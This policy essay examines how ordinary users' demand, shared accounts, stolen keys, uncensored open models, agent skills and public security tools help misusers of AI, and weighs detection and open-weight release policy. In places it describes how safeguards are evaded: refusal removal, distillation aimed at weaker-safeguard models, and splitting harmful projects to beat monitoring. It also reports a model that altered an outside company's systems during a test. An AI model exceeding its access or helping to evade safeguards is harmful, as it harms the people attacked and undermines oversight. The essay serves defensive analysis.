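How the researchers chose accounts could also explain part of the rise. Of the accounts Anthropic banned, they included only those with enough detail to classify the user's methods. If investigators became better at finding serious intrusions, or kept fuller records of them, the later accounts would score higher even if misuse had stayed the same. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also found users asking for less help developing malware and more help working inside networks they had already entered. This supports a real change in behaviour, but it comes from the same selected accounts.

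GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, compared with a median of 16. But several low-risk accounts used more than 30, and across accounts the number of techniques was only weakly related to the score (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match). Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it linked its tools and let Claude run them.

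The campaign report supports this, but the score is weak evidence for it. None of the score's three parts measures how a group links its tools, and GTG-1002 would have received a high mark for damage anyway because it broke into government systems. Among the other accounts, the 54 that used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. This suggests something slightly different, that hands-on work during an intrusion matters more than the number of methods.

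### The gain to defenders

AI agents could make testing affordable for organisations that now do very little of it. In December 2025, an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human testers on a working network of about 8,000 computers and other devices, at $18 an hour, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools. At that rate, a 40-hour test would cost $720. Defenders can also give an agent passwords and internal documents that an outsider would have to steal. AI providers can offer verified defenders help that they refuse to others.

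But an attacker can run the same agent just as cheaply and needs only one way in. The defender gains nothing from a test until someone fixes what it found. Erdman describes organisations that have 10,000 known weaknesses and close the 2,000 easiest, which improves their statistics but may leave the most dangerous ones open. Cheaper testing would mostly add to their list of unfixed weaknesses. It would help more at organisations that have staff to make repairs but can't afford a tester.

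### What a state saves by using common tools

GTG-1002 was well funded and could probably have written its own scanners and password crackers, or had Claude write them. By contrast, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used its own malware for Windows computers and phones, and AI agents rebuilt it whenever a security product detected it.

By using public tools, GTG-1002 saved development time and probably revealed less about itself. Investigators can sometimes connect attacks through an unusual piece of malware, but a scanner that testers everywhere use gives them little evidence of who ran it. This may be why governments with their own programmers have also used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. But defenders know the common tools well, and in 2022 Google published rules for detecting illicit versions of Cobalt Strike. Criminals' use of a shared commercial tool also makes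 legal action against them easier, as an editor's note in SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) points out.

GTG-1002 depended more on Claude than on any particular tool. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts, but nobody could take back the open-source software or the connections the group had built. Because MCP works with many models, the group could have connected the same tools to another model, including an open-weight one that no provider monitors.

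The activist and the criminal probably gained more from public tools than the state group did. A government can pay programmers to build an attack framework, while someone working alone would have had to build one or carry out more of each attack by hand. AI coding tools are also narrowing this gap. The activist used Claude to write a search engine for stolen personal data and a new attack on websites, neither of which came from a public framework.

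## What the cases share and how much the crowd mattered

In each of the seven cases, ordinary users helped create something that misusers later used. The cases differ in how well investigators have documented the misuse and in what the misusers could have used instead.

| Case | What ordinary users supplied | Who misused it | Evidence of misuse | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resold access to closed models | Steady demand, and traffic to hide among | A dating-app studio | Anthropic's account records | The studio's own accounts, though it would have needed many more |
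| Distillation by rival laboratories | Shared account pools and real conversations | Alibaba, DeepSeek, SenseTime and others | Anthropic's attributions, which outsiders cannot check | Their own accounts, their own customers' conversations or paid experts |
| Stolen keys and open servers | Leaked keys and unprotected computers | ShinyHunters affiliates and a political activist | Good for keys; mostly attempts on decoys for servers | A paid or resold account, or a home computer for small models |
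| Uncensored language models | Modified models in files that are ready to run | Hacking services and forum users | Models identified behind some services, but no known victim | Heretic, or rewording requests to an ordinary model |
| Image-model adapters | Adapters, guides and advice | People making sexual deepfakes | Requests and exchanges on public sites | Nudification sites and general image editors |
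| Agent skills | An audience, and honest skills that made fakes plausible | Password thieves | Confirmed malicious skills, but no count of victims | Browser extensions and code libraries |
| Security-testing tools | Customers' money, free software and a believable cover story | Ransomware groups and the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 | Server scans, attack investigations and Anthropic's records | Other public tools, or custom ones |

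### Use and dependence

A misuser may use a resource just because it is convenient. Investigators can often prove that someone used a stolen key or a public tool, but it is harder to show that the person depended on it, meaning that without it they would have done less harm, done it later, or needed more money or effort to do it.

The activist who attacked European political parties is one of the clearest cases of dependence, because stolen keys were harder to trace and ban than an ordinary subscription would have been. GTG-1002 depended less strongly on open-source attack tools, because it could have replaced them with more time. Many beginners on deepfake forums asked strangers for adapters and instructions because they didn't know how to make the images themselves.

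In other cases, the evidence shows only that ordinary users and misusers used the same resources. One reseller network mixed laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, but nobody has shown that the laboratories would have struggled without those customers. The evidence on uncensored models is slightly better. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 212 malicious AI services, which identified eight underlying models and found that some services used uncensored ones. The survey shows that criminals use such models, but not what they would have done without them.

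The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that uncensored models do little harm. As NPR points out, developers cannot see what people ask a model that runs on a private computer.

The best clues come from misusers who switched from one resource to another. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, already had other access when they took their victims' keys. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to copying an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker.

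Examples like these probably make switching look easier than it is, because investigators can see a misuser move to a second pool of accounts but find little trace of one who gives up. Nobody has measured how much money or effort the switches took.

### How a crowd lowers costs

A simple formula shows how ordinary customers can make a service cheaper for a misuser. Suppose a reseller spends a fixed amount *F* on its gateway, *N* customers share that cost equally, and a customer's own usage costs a further *v*. To cover its costs, the reseller must charge that customer:

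*F*/*N* + *v*

A misuser benefits from a crowd but doesn't need an enormous one, because most of the saving comes from the first customers to share the cost. Suppose the gateway costs $100,000. Each of 10 customers would have to pay $10,000 towards it, while each of 1,000 would pay $100 and each of 10,000 would pay $10. Growing from 1,000 customers to 10,000 therefore saves each person only $90. If half of the 10,000 customers then left, each remaining customer's share would rise to just $20.

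The saving from sharing costs also depends on how much usage the misuser needs. Someone who needs $50 worth would pay $100,050 if they built the gateway alone, but $60 as one of 10,000 customers, a difference that can decide whether a small operator acts at all. A laboratory that needs $1 million worth would pay $1.1 million alone and about $1 million with the others, so sharing saves it roughly 9% and makes little difference.

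Willison points out that resellers mostly use open-source gateway software, so their real fixed costs may be much lower than $100,000. They still have to find accounts, take payments and replace banned accounts. The formula fits free software and models less well, because their creators have already paid the fixed cost and another copy costs almost nothing. Ordinary users matter there mainly because they give someone a reason to write the program and keep it working.

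### How a crowd makes detection harder

A second illustration shows how innocent accounts provide cover for malicious ones. Suppose a provider has 100 malicious accounts and a detector that flags 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. The table shows what happens as the total number of accounts grows.

| | 10,000 accounts | 1,000,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 99 | 99 |
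| Innocent accounts flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | about 1% |

The detector finds the same 99 malicious accounts in both cases, but acting on its flags is much harder for the larger service. If an investigator needs ten minutes for each flag, the smaller service needs 33 hours of work and the larger one about 1,683. If the larger service banned every flagged account without checking, it would cut off nearly 10,000 innocent customers.

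Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems of this kind. For half of its flags among a million accounts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent account in 10,000, instead of one in 100. Catching the last malicious account would barely raise the share of correct flags.

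How well innocent accounts hide malicious ones depends on their proportion, not just their number. If the larger service had 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 100, half of its flags would be correct, as on the smaller service. Growth therefore protects misusers only if it increases the proportion of innocent accounts.

A provider can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. In the example with a million accounts, suppose a second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. Both checks would flag about 98 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones, so about half of the accounts flagged twice would be malicious. But misuse continues while the provider waits, and the mistakes may not be independent, since an honest security tester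 can look suspicious every day.

Linking accounts is often more effective. Suppose the provider can sort the million accounts into groups of ten that behave alike, and the 100 malicious accounts make up ten of those groups. It investigates a group only if the detector flags at least five of its accounts. Nearly every malicious group would qualify. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that an innocent group qualifies is about one in 40 million, so the provider would probably investigate no innocent groups. Real results would be worse, because students with the same assignment or staff using the same software may trigger the detector for the same reason.

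Accounts in a large operation are easier to link because their requests repeat the same patterns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which a busy programmer's agent might also send. But the campaign also added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, which investigators could look for across accounts. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious reseller accounts to a single organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

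Qian describes Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations and accounts. It exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write search-engine spam. She warns that Clio would have much more trouble detecting a harmful project that someone had divided into innocent-looking steps and sent through different resellers. Operators can also vary their work on purpose. The dating-app studio gave the code in its apps different names to defeat the similarity checks app stores use to link them.

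Linking can also identify a reseller without identifying the misuser. The virus researcher's grant application came through a relay, and Anthropic traced logins at that relay to the same proxies as a banned account farm. Anthropic could not tell from that link which of the relay's customers wrote the application or why, and only the content of the requests could help answer those questions.

### Do the most capable misusers need ordinary users?

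The strongest objection to the enabling effect is that the most dangerous misusers need it least. A government can hire programmers, and a large AI company can buy computers and pay experts to write training examples. If these groups can replace everything the crowd supplies, restricting ordinary users would greatly inconvenience them while preventing little serious harm.

Several cases support the objection. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006, for example, used its own malware. Another group in Anthropic's September report, GTG-10007, continuously searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, so the group doesn't need to wait for a hobbyist to publish an attack.

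But capable groups still save time by using other people's work. GTG-20006 could surely have written its own tool for automating WhatsApp, but it used WPPConnect, an open-source library, to secretly copy victims' conversations. Alibaba's ready-made second pool of accounts also saved it time after a ban. The saving matters most when a misuser is in a hurry, for example because a flaw will soon be fixed or a new model has just come out.

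Staying hidden may matter more to a well-funded group than saving money or time. It is also the hardest benefit to produce alone. A government's own tools can identify it, and if it creates thousands of fake accounts, they tend to resemble one another. As Dingledine and Mathewson argued about Tor, an organisation cannot hide in a network that only it uses. The objection is therefore weaker for cover than for tools.

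Even so, nobody has shown that misusers need the cover of ordinary users' activity. The researcher who reached Claude through a rented server had no reseller's other customers to hide among. Anthropic also detected the laboratories' campaigns, GTG-1002 and the activist despite the innocent activity around them. But this evidence leaves out operations that were never detected, so the known cases probably understate the value of cover.

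People with less skill or money gain much more than governments do. Help that saves a government a week may let a beginner do something for the first time. There are also many more beginners, so modest harm by each can add up, as it does with sexual deepfakes.

AI is also changing who counts as capable. Two of GTG-10007's operators were undergraduates, and Anthropic says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. If a model can write a scanner or work out how to use one, published attack tools become less important for everyone. Access to the model then matters more, including access through resellers, stolen keys and open weights. The objection is likely to get stronger for security tools, but not for access to the best closed models, which misusers can't build themselves.

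### What defenders gain from a large user base

Ordinary users also pay for defence, and the same cost formula applies. If a monitoring team costs $10 million a year, a provider with 10,000 customers spends $1,000 per customer on it, while a provider with 10 million customers spends $1. The larger provider can afford specialists in fraud, biology and computer security that the smaller one cannot.

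A large provider also sees more misuse. Anthropic argues that as more people use AI models, providers learn things about real threats that even governments do not know. It banned the dating-app studio's accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with Apple and Google, which let them act on parts of the business that Anthropic could not see, such as the images and the app-store listings.

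Defenders also benefit when tools are popular. Cobalt Strike had so many users that it was worthwhile for Google to publish rules for detecting illicit copies and for Microsoft to search the internet for Cobalt Strike servers. ClawHub's popularity attracted both thieves and the security companies that found the thieves' skills. Many small organisations rely on free testing tools and would be less safe without them.

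These benefits do not automatically keep up with the misuse. In the detection example, the number of accounts grew a hundredfold, so the false-alarm rate had to fall about a hundredfold to keep half the flags correct. More revenue can pay for better detectors and more investigators, but these may not improve accuracy that much, and a provider can also spend the money on something else.

Monitoring can also expose ordinary users' private information. Anthropic found evidence of misuse in material that included company documents and customers' private data. Rival laboratories had forwarded some of it without their customers' knowledge. People who run models at home avoid this inspection but also give up the protection that monitoring provides.

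### Responsibility for small contributions

A student who buys resold access makes the market slightly larger and gives misusers slightly more cover. Her own effect is tiny, but the market would not exist without customers like her. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes the problem this raises for anyone who judges acts by their results. Many acts of the same kind can together have bad results even though no single act seems to make a difference.

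In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. In one of his thought experiments, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of one press, but together the presses cause severe pain. If only the noticeable effects of each press counted, no torturer would have done anything wrong. Parfit concludes that each of these "harmless torturers", as he calls them, acts very wrongly.

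His argument applies to people who know that their acts together make others suffer and who expect enough people to join in, so it does not easily extend to the student. Most customers of a reseller do not know that a laboratory or a fraudster uses the same service. The student also gets help with her work, whereas the torturers' button does nothing useful.

Parfit also limits the group that causes a harm to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it if they had all acted differently. He points out that adding the film star Fred Astaire to a list of killers does not make him one of them. In most of the seven cases, the misuser could have prevented the harm alone by not attacking anyone, so on this test the student, like Astaire, is not part of the group.

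The same test could excuse intermediaries too easily. Parfit counts even a remote contribution as harmful if the harm would not have happened without it, so the test would cover a sale by a reseller that the misuser could not replace. But a reseller with ten competitors could say that the misuser would otherwise have bought from one of them.

Parfit gave a better answer in his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), where he withdrew his appeal to what groups do and returned to the effects of single acts. Nefsky describes this general approach as arguing that the individual act does make a difference, or at least might. Parfit says people should weigh the good and bad effects they have reason to expect, each multiplied by its chance of happening. A reseller can seldom be certain that a rival would serve the same customer as quickly or cheaply, so the existence of competitors is a poor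 excuse if it has good reason to suspect fraud.

The cost illustration shows how little this approach requires of the student. If she left a service with 10,000 customers, each remaining customer's share of the gateway's cost would rise by about a tenth of a cent, which adds up to about $10. If ten of those customers were misusers, her custom would be saving them about one cent in total. Her case differs from the torturers' because almost all the benefit of her custom goes to harmless people, whereas all the effects of the torturers' actions fall on their victims.

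Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore such small effects, but questions his main arguments for this, including the claim that pain can worsen by an amount too small to notice. That dispute matters less here because a tenth of a cent is measurable.

Parfit's warning about small chances applies more strongly to people who make one decision for many others. He gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail catastrophically. With enough components and reactors, a disaster would soon happen. A software developer who chooses a default setting is in a similar position. A misuser may be unlikely to find any one open server, but the developer's default can expose thousands of them, while a careless owner exposes only one.

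Ordinary users may still have some duties. Kahn argues that when uncoordinated acts combine to cause harm, individuals should help create institutions that can reliably prevent it, and should avoid such acts when serious harm is likely soon. For the student, this might mean supporting reasonable rules and avoiding a reseller that she knows deals in stolen keys, but it would not require her to investigate all the other customers.

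Blaming one party does not excuse another. Parfit writes in the draft that blame is not a fixed quantity to share out, and that two people who commit a murder together do not each deserve half of it. A reseller that ignores obvious fraud can be at fault without the fraudster being any less guilty.

### Where control lies

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues that people should answer for the choices they control. A person who builds a fraudulent website with Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws. Buytaert also points out that in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. By the same reasoning, an intermediary's responsibility grows with what it can see.

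Control is useful only if misusers cannot easily get around it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that the resale networks have "no single points of failure", because new accounts replace banned ones. That is true of the sellers, but every genuine Claude request must still go through Anthropic or a cloud company that offers Claude. Anthropic and these cloud companies have more control than any reseller, even if they cannot see who sent the request. In the distillation cases, the laboratories also control their own conduct, and a few managers at each could end a campaign.

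Control over stolen keys is more divided, because thousands of customers decide where to store their keys, while the provider can cancel any key and set spending limits. Each owner of an open server controls one machine, Ollama's developers choose the default for new installations, and cloud companies can contact many owners at once.

Uncensored models show that a concentrated supply does not always give anyone control. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, ten accounts published 45% of the models and copies it identified. Removing those accounts might slow the supply only until others replaced them. Hugging Face and Ollama have more influence than these accounts because they decide which models newcomers can easily find and install.

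The adapter trade was more vulnerable because so much of it took place on Civitai, which relied on payment companies. Pressure from those companies helped get the models removed from the site, but they stayed in circulation. Agent skills depend even more on central decisions. A marketplace can remove a malicious skill from its catalogue, and an agent's developer can limit what any skill may do, including any the marketplace missed.

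Fortra has some control over Cobalt Strike, even over pirated copies, but nobody has similar control over PentAGI or Metasploit. If an attacker connects either tool to a closed model, the model's provider can cut off access to the model. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, any remaining control lies with the organisation under attack.

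## Deciding whether to release model weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have copied them, so it has to judge the danger before releasing them. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm that publishing would add to what would happen anyway. For example, if a new open model writes convincing phishing emails but criminals can already get equally good ones elsewhere for almost nothing, publishing the model adds very little phishing, even if its emails look alarming in a test.

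### The position in 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this comparison to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Tse, Galeev and colleagues write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that the comparison helps resolve arguments about open models, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

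The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same test in July 2024, after President Biden ordered a study of open models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and concluded that the evidence was too limited to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

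NTIA's comparisons were reasonable at the time but are now out of date. Its *Public Safety* chapter found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By November 2025, three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon (second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). NTIA had also acknowledged a weakness in its advice, warning that evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

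### Tools that do not exist yet

OpenAI ran one of the most thorough marginal-risk tests before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, then compared it with models people could already use, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

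*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology, and that the other open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models and released it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of uncensored versions followed.

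OpenAI's test accounted for versions with their refusals removed, which a developer can make and test itself. Software that nobody has written yet is much harder to account for. For example, the program Heretic made it easier to uncensor models that were already public.

In a more recent example, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for AI penetration testing, running on a DeepSeek model. Testing the model alone would not have measured what the tool added. But DeepSeek also sells access through an API, so the attacker may not have needed the published weights.

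Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training, tools or ability to act as an agent changes materially. The developer of a closed model can act on the new result, but if the weights are already public, the result mostly helps in deciding whether to release the next model's weights.

### A baseline that keeps rising

If each model is compared only with whatever is already available at its release, many small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total without any one of them looking serious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring what a release adds.

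In an example with invented numbers, criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year. Five developers publish models a year apart, and each developer's test predicts that its model will add four attacks a year. The tests are accurate for the models alone, but the community then builds tools that add another six.

| Release | Attacks a year before release | Increase predicted by the test | Attacks a year once tools exist |
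|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 4 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 130 |
| 4 | 130 | 4 | 140 |
| 5 | 140 | 4 | 150 |

The five tests predict 20 extra attacks in total, but the actual increase is 50. The other 30 never count against any release, because the next test includes them in its baseline. The last release looks safer than the first, since four extra attacks are 4% of a baseline of 100 but only 2.9% of 140. If the developers had agreed at the start on a limit of 130 attacks a year, the fourth release would have exceeded it.

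The framework from Tse and colleagues is partly open to the same error. It reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, with only light measures for models well below them. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model well below them in 2026 may be more dangerous than anything available in 2024. Tse and colleagues do recognise that small risks can add up, and recommend reviewing the threshold periodically.

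### Does one refusal achieve anything?

Developers who favour release reply, reasonably, that withholding a model prevents almost nothing if an equivalent one is already public, and deprives ordinary users of a useful product. Suppose, in the illustration, that the fourth developer refuses to release its model but a rival publishes an equally capable one five months later. Counting the tools as well, the refusal prevents five-twelfths of ten attacks, or about four, but it would prevent almost none if the rival's model were already out.

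Petropoulos and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They describe OpenAI's comparison with existing models as a "moving target" that shifts with each new release.

Two models with the same test scores may not be equally useful to a misuser. People build tools around popular models, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that a company's software can become an industry standard, as was happening with Meta's Llama. A model from a famous company may therefore attract far more compressed copies, guides and applications than an equally capable one from a little-known company. A fair comparison with existing alternatives should consider how easy they are to use as well as what they can do.

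The reply is also about one developer acting alone. A rule covering every developer would remove the rival's model too, but only where the rule applied.

### The dispute in 2026

Much of the American argument is about models from China. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese. By July, some US officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on these Chinese models in response to distillation.

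On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restricting open models. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also say that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that anyone can examine an open model for weaknesses.

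Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, had not signed the open letter urging U.S. support for open-weight models. OpenAI soon did, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists it among 32 signatories. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the total at 235 by 2 August. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.

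The argument about defenders is strong, as small organisations' use of free penetration-testing tools shows. The signatories are less convincing when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can withdraw, but by the time open weights have caused demonstrated harm, nobody can undo their release.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the industry's campaign succeeded too well. The Trump administration had started a voluntary safety review of AI models that apparently left out those with open weights. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse them from testing. His best example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached an outside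 company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy asks why publishing them should exempt that version from the same scrutiny, and it is hard to find a good reason. Such an accident can happen without a misuser, and once the weights are public, the developer cannot force people to install a corrected version.

Opponents say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. A good answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did, so that the review measures what a misuser could get. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through distillation or further training. This answer is weaker because it understates the difference between open and closed models. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that a closed model's provider can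 inspect the data customers send for training and add its own safety examples, and that these measures don't work reliably once the weights are public.

MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. He argues that most people need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to get or run a large model, and US law can reach both. This is his answer to the usual objection that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Civitai's ban on models of real people gives him some support, since it made those models harder for newcomers to find even though copies survived. NTIA likewise expected legal takedowns to work better against large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A ban would therefore do much more to shrink the community that builds tools than to stop a group that already had a copy and its own computers.

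In their November 2026 report, which followed a seven-month investigation, the House chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, an inventory of the AI components in products, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that Congress had advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

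These measures deal mainly with dependence on China, not with misuse. A criminal can still download a Chinese model after a federal contractor stops using it. Some American programmers might stop writing tools for Chinese models, but others elsewhere could continue. The chairs also warn that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An equally capable American open model could have the same weakness. Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open models, so his proposal depends on finding safeguards that still work after the weights are published.

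The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers in place of a choice between open and closed. Developers would have to meet stricter conditions to publish more capable models and show credible evidence that the risks were manageable. The centre wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests. It uses a 2025 example to show what happens without common standards. Anthropic treated its closed Opus 4 model as a possible aid to makers of biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an update to R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The centre acknowledges that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's own tests of danger, so R1 may not have posed the same risk.

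Tiers would help with the rising baseline if their thresholds were fixed in absolute terms, but not if they simply followed the leading closed models. Tse and colleagues add that a developer should publish weights without restrictions only if the risk would be acceptable even from uncensored and maliciously trained versions of the model.

### How the EU counts users

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already takes a model's popularity into account. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can add other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's reach and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if it has been made available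 to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Counting users makes sense if a larger community produces more tools, but counting registered users suits models that people reach through an account. A popular open model could have very few registered users, because someone who downloads a compressed copy from a redistributor and runs it at home has not registered with the developer. The number of modified versions and applications would better measure the tooling around the model, although one person can upload hundreds of near-identical files.

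The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely, and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so the most capable open models face duties in the EU that the American review apparently does not impose. Tse and colleagues list these duties as evaluation, adversarial testing, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity.

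A company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk can take on the developer's duties. It is less clear whether a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals would too, because this adds little to what the model can do but makes it easier to misuse.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few trusted groups before everyone else. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights last.

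Partners can find flaws during the early stages, and the API stage lets the developer see what people try to do with the model. These stages don't affect the tooling that appears once the weights are out, and uncensored copies of GLM-5.3 were on Hugging Face by early October. Waiting a few weeks does little harm to ordinary users. It does more harm to independent researchers and small security firms that are not on the vetted list, because their better-connected competitors get a head start. A developer can also stop at the API stage and keep control over accounts, but then users lose the privacy and independence of running the model themselves.

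### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents from its training data. Uncensoring such a model makes it willing to answer but does not supply the missing knowledge. Filtering the data therefore addresses the enabling effect more directly than most measures, since the community can keep compressing and sharing the model without making that knowledge available.

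Bengio and colleagues report that filtering is more robust than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. Researchers reversed unlearning by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. In more recent work cited by Tse and colleagues, researchers defeated leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues also report that filtered models resisted malicious training far better than models patched afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

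Filtering can still fail if a misuser supplies the missing material. A filtered model can use a dangerous document that someone includes with a question. A skilled user can also train the model on new data. NTIA cites Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Less than a month after its release, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans.

The method also works much better against some dangers than others. Bengio and colleagues say it seems more effective against complex tasks, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It works poorly against hacking because the knowledge that helps attackers also helps programmers and security testers. It would do little against sexual deepfakes, since an adapter can supply the missing face. Biologists would lose some legitimate help, but most other users would hardly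 notice.

### Delaying release

A delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter estimate comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so those tests don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

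GLM-5.2 was the best open model in AISI's July tests. The Decoder reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, beat it but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits. According to the House chairs, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap therefore varies with the model and the test, so a fixed delay could be too short or needlessly long.

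Delaying a model's release also delays the tools the community would build around it, but this helps only if defenders use the time. Meanwhile, ordinary users have to pay for closed models or make do with older open ones. Closed models can cost much more. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $0.28 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability on such tasks. Low prices also help misusers, particularly those who make many attempts.

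### Monitoring after release

Developers cannot see how people use released models in private, so Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring public copies and modified versions, sharing incident reports, and looking for clues in the abuse of similar closed models. Governments can also test open models without the developer's help. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

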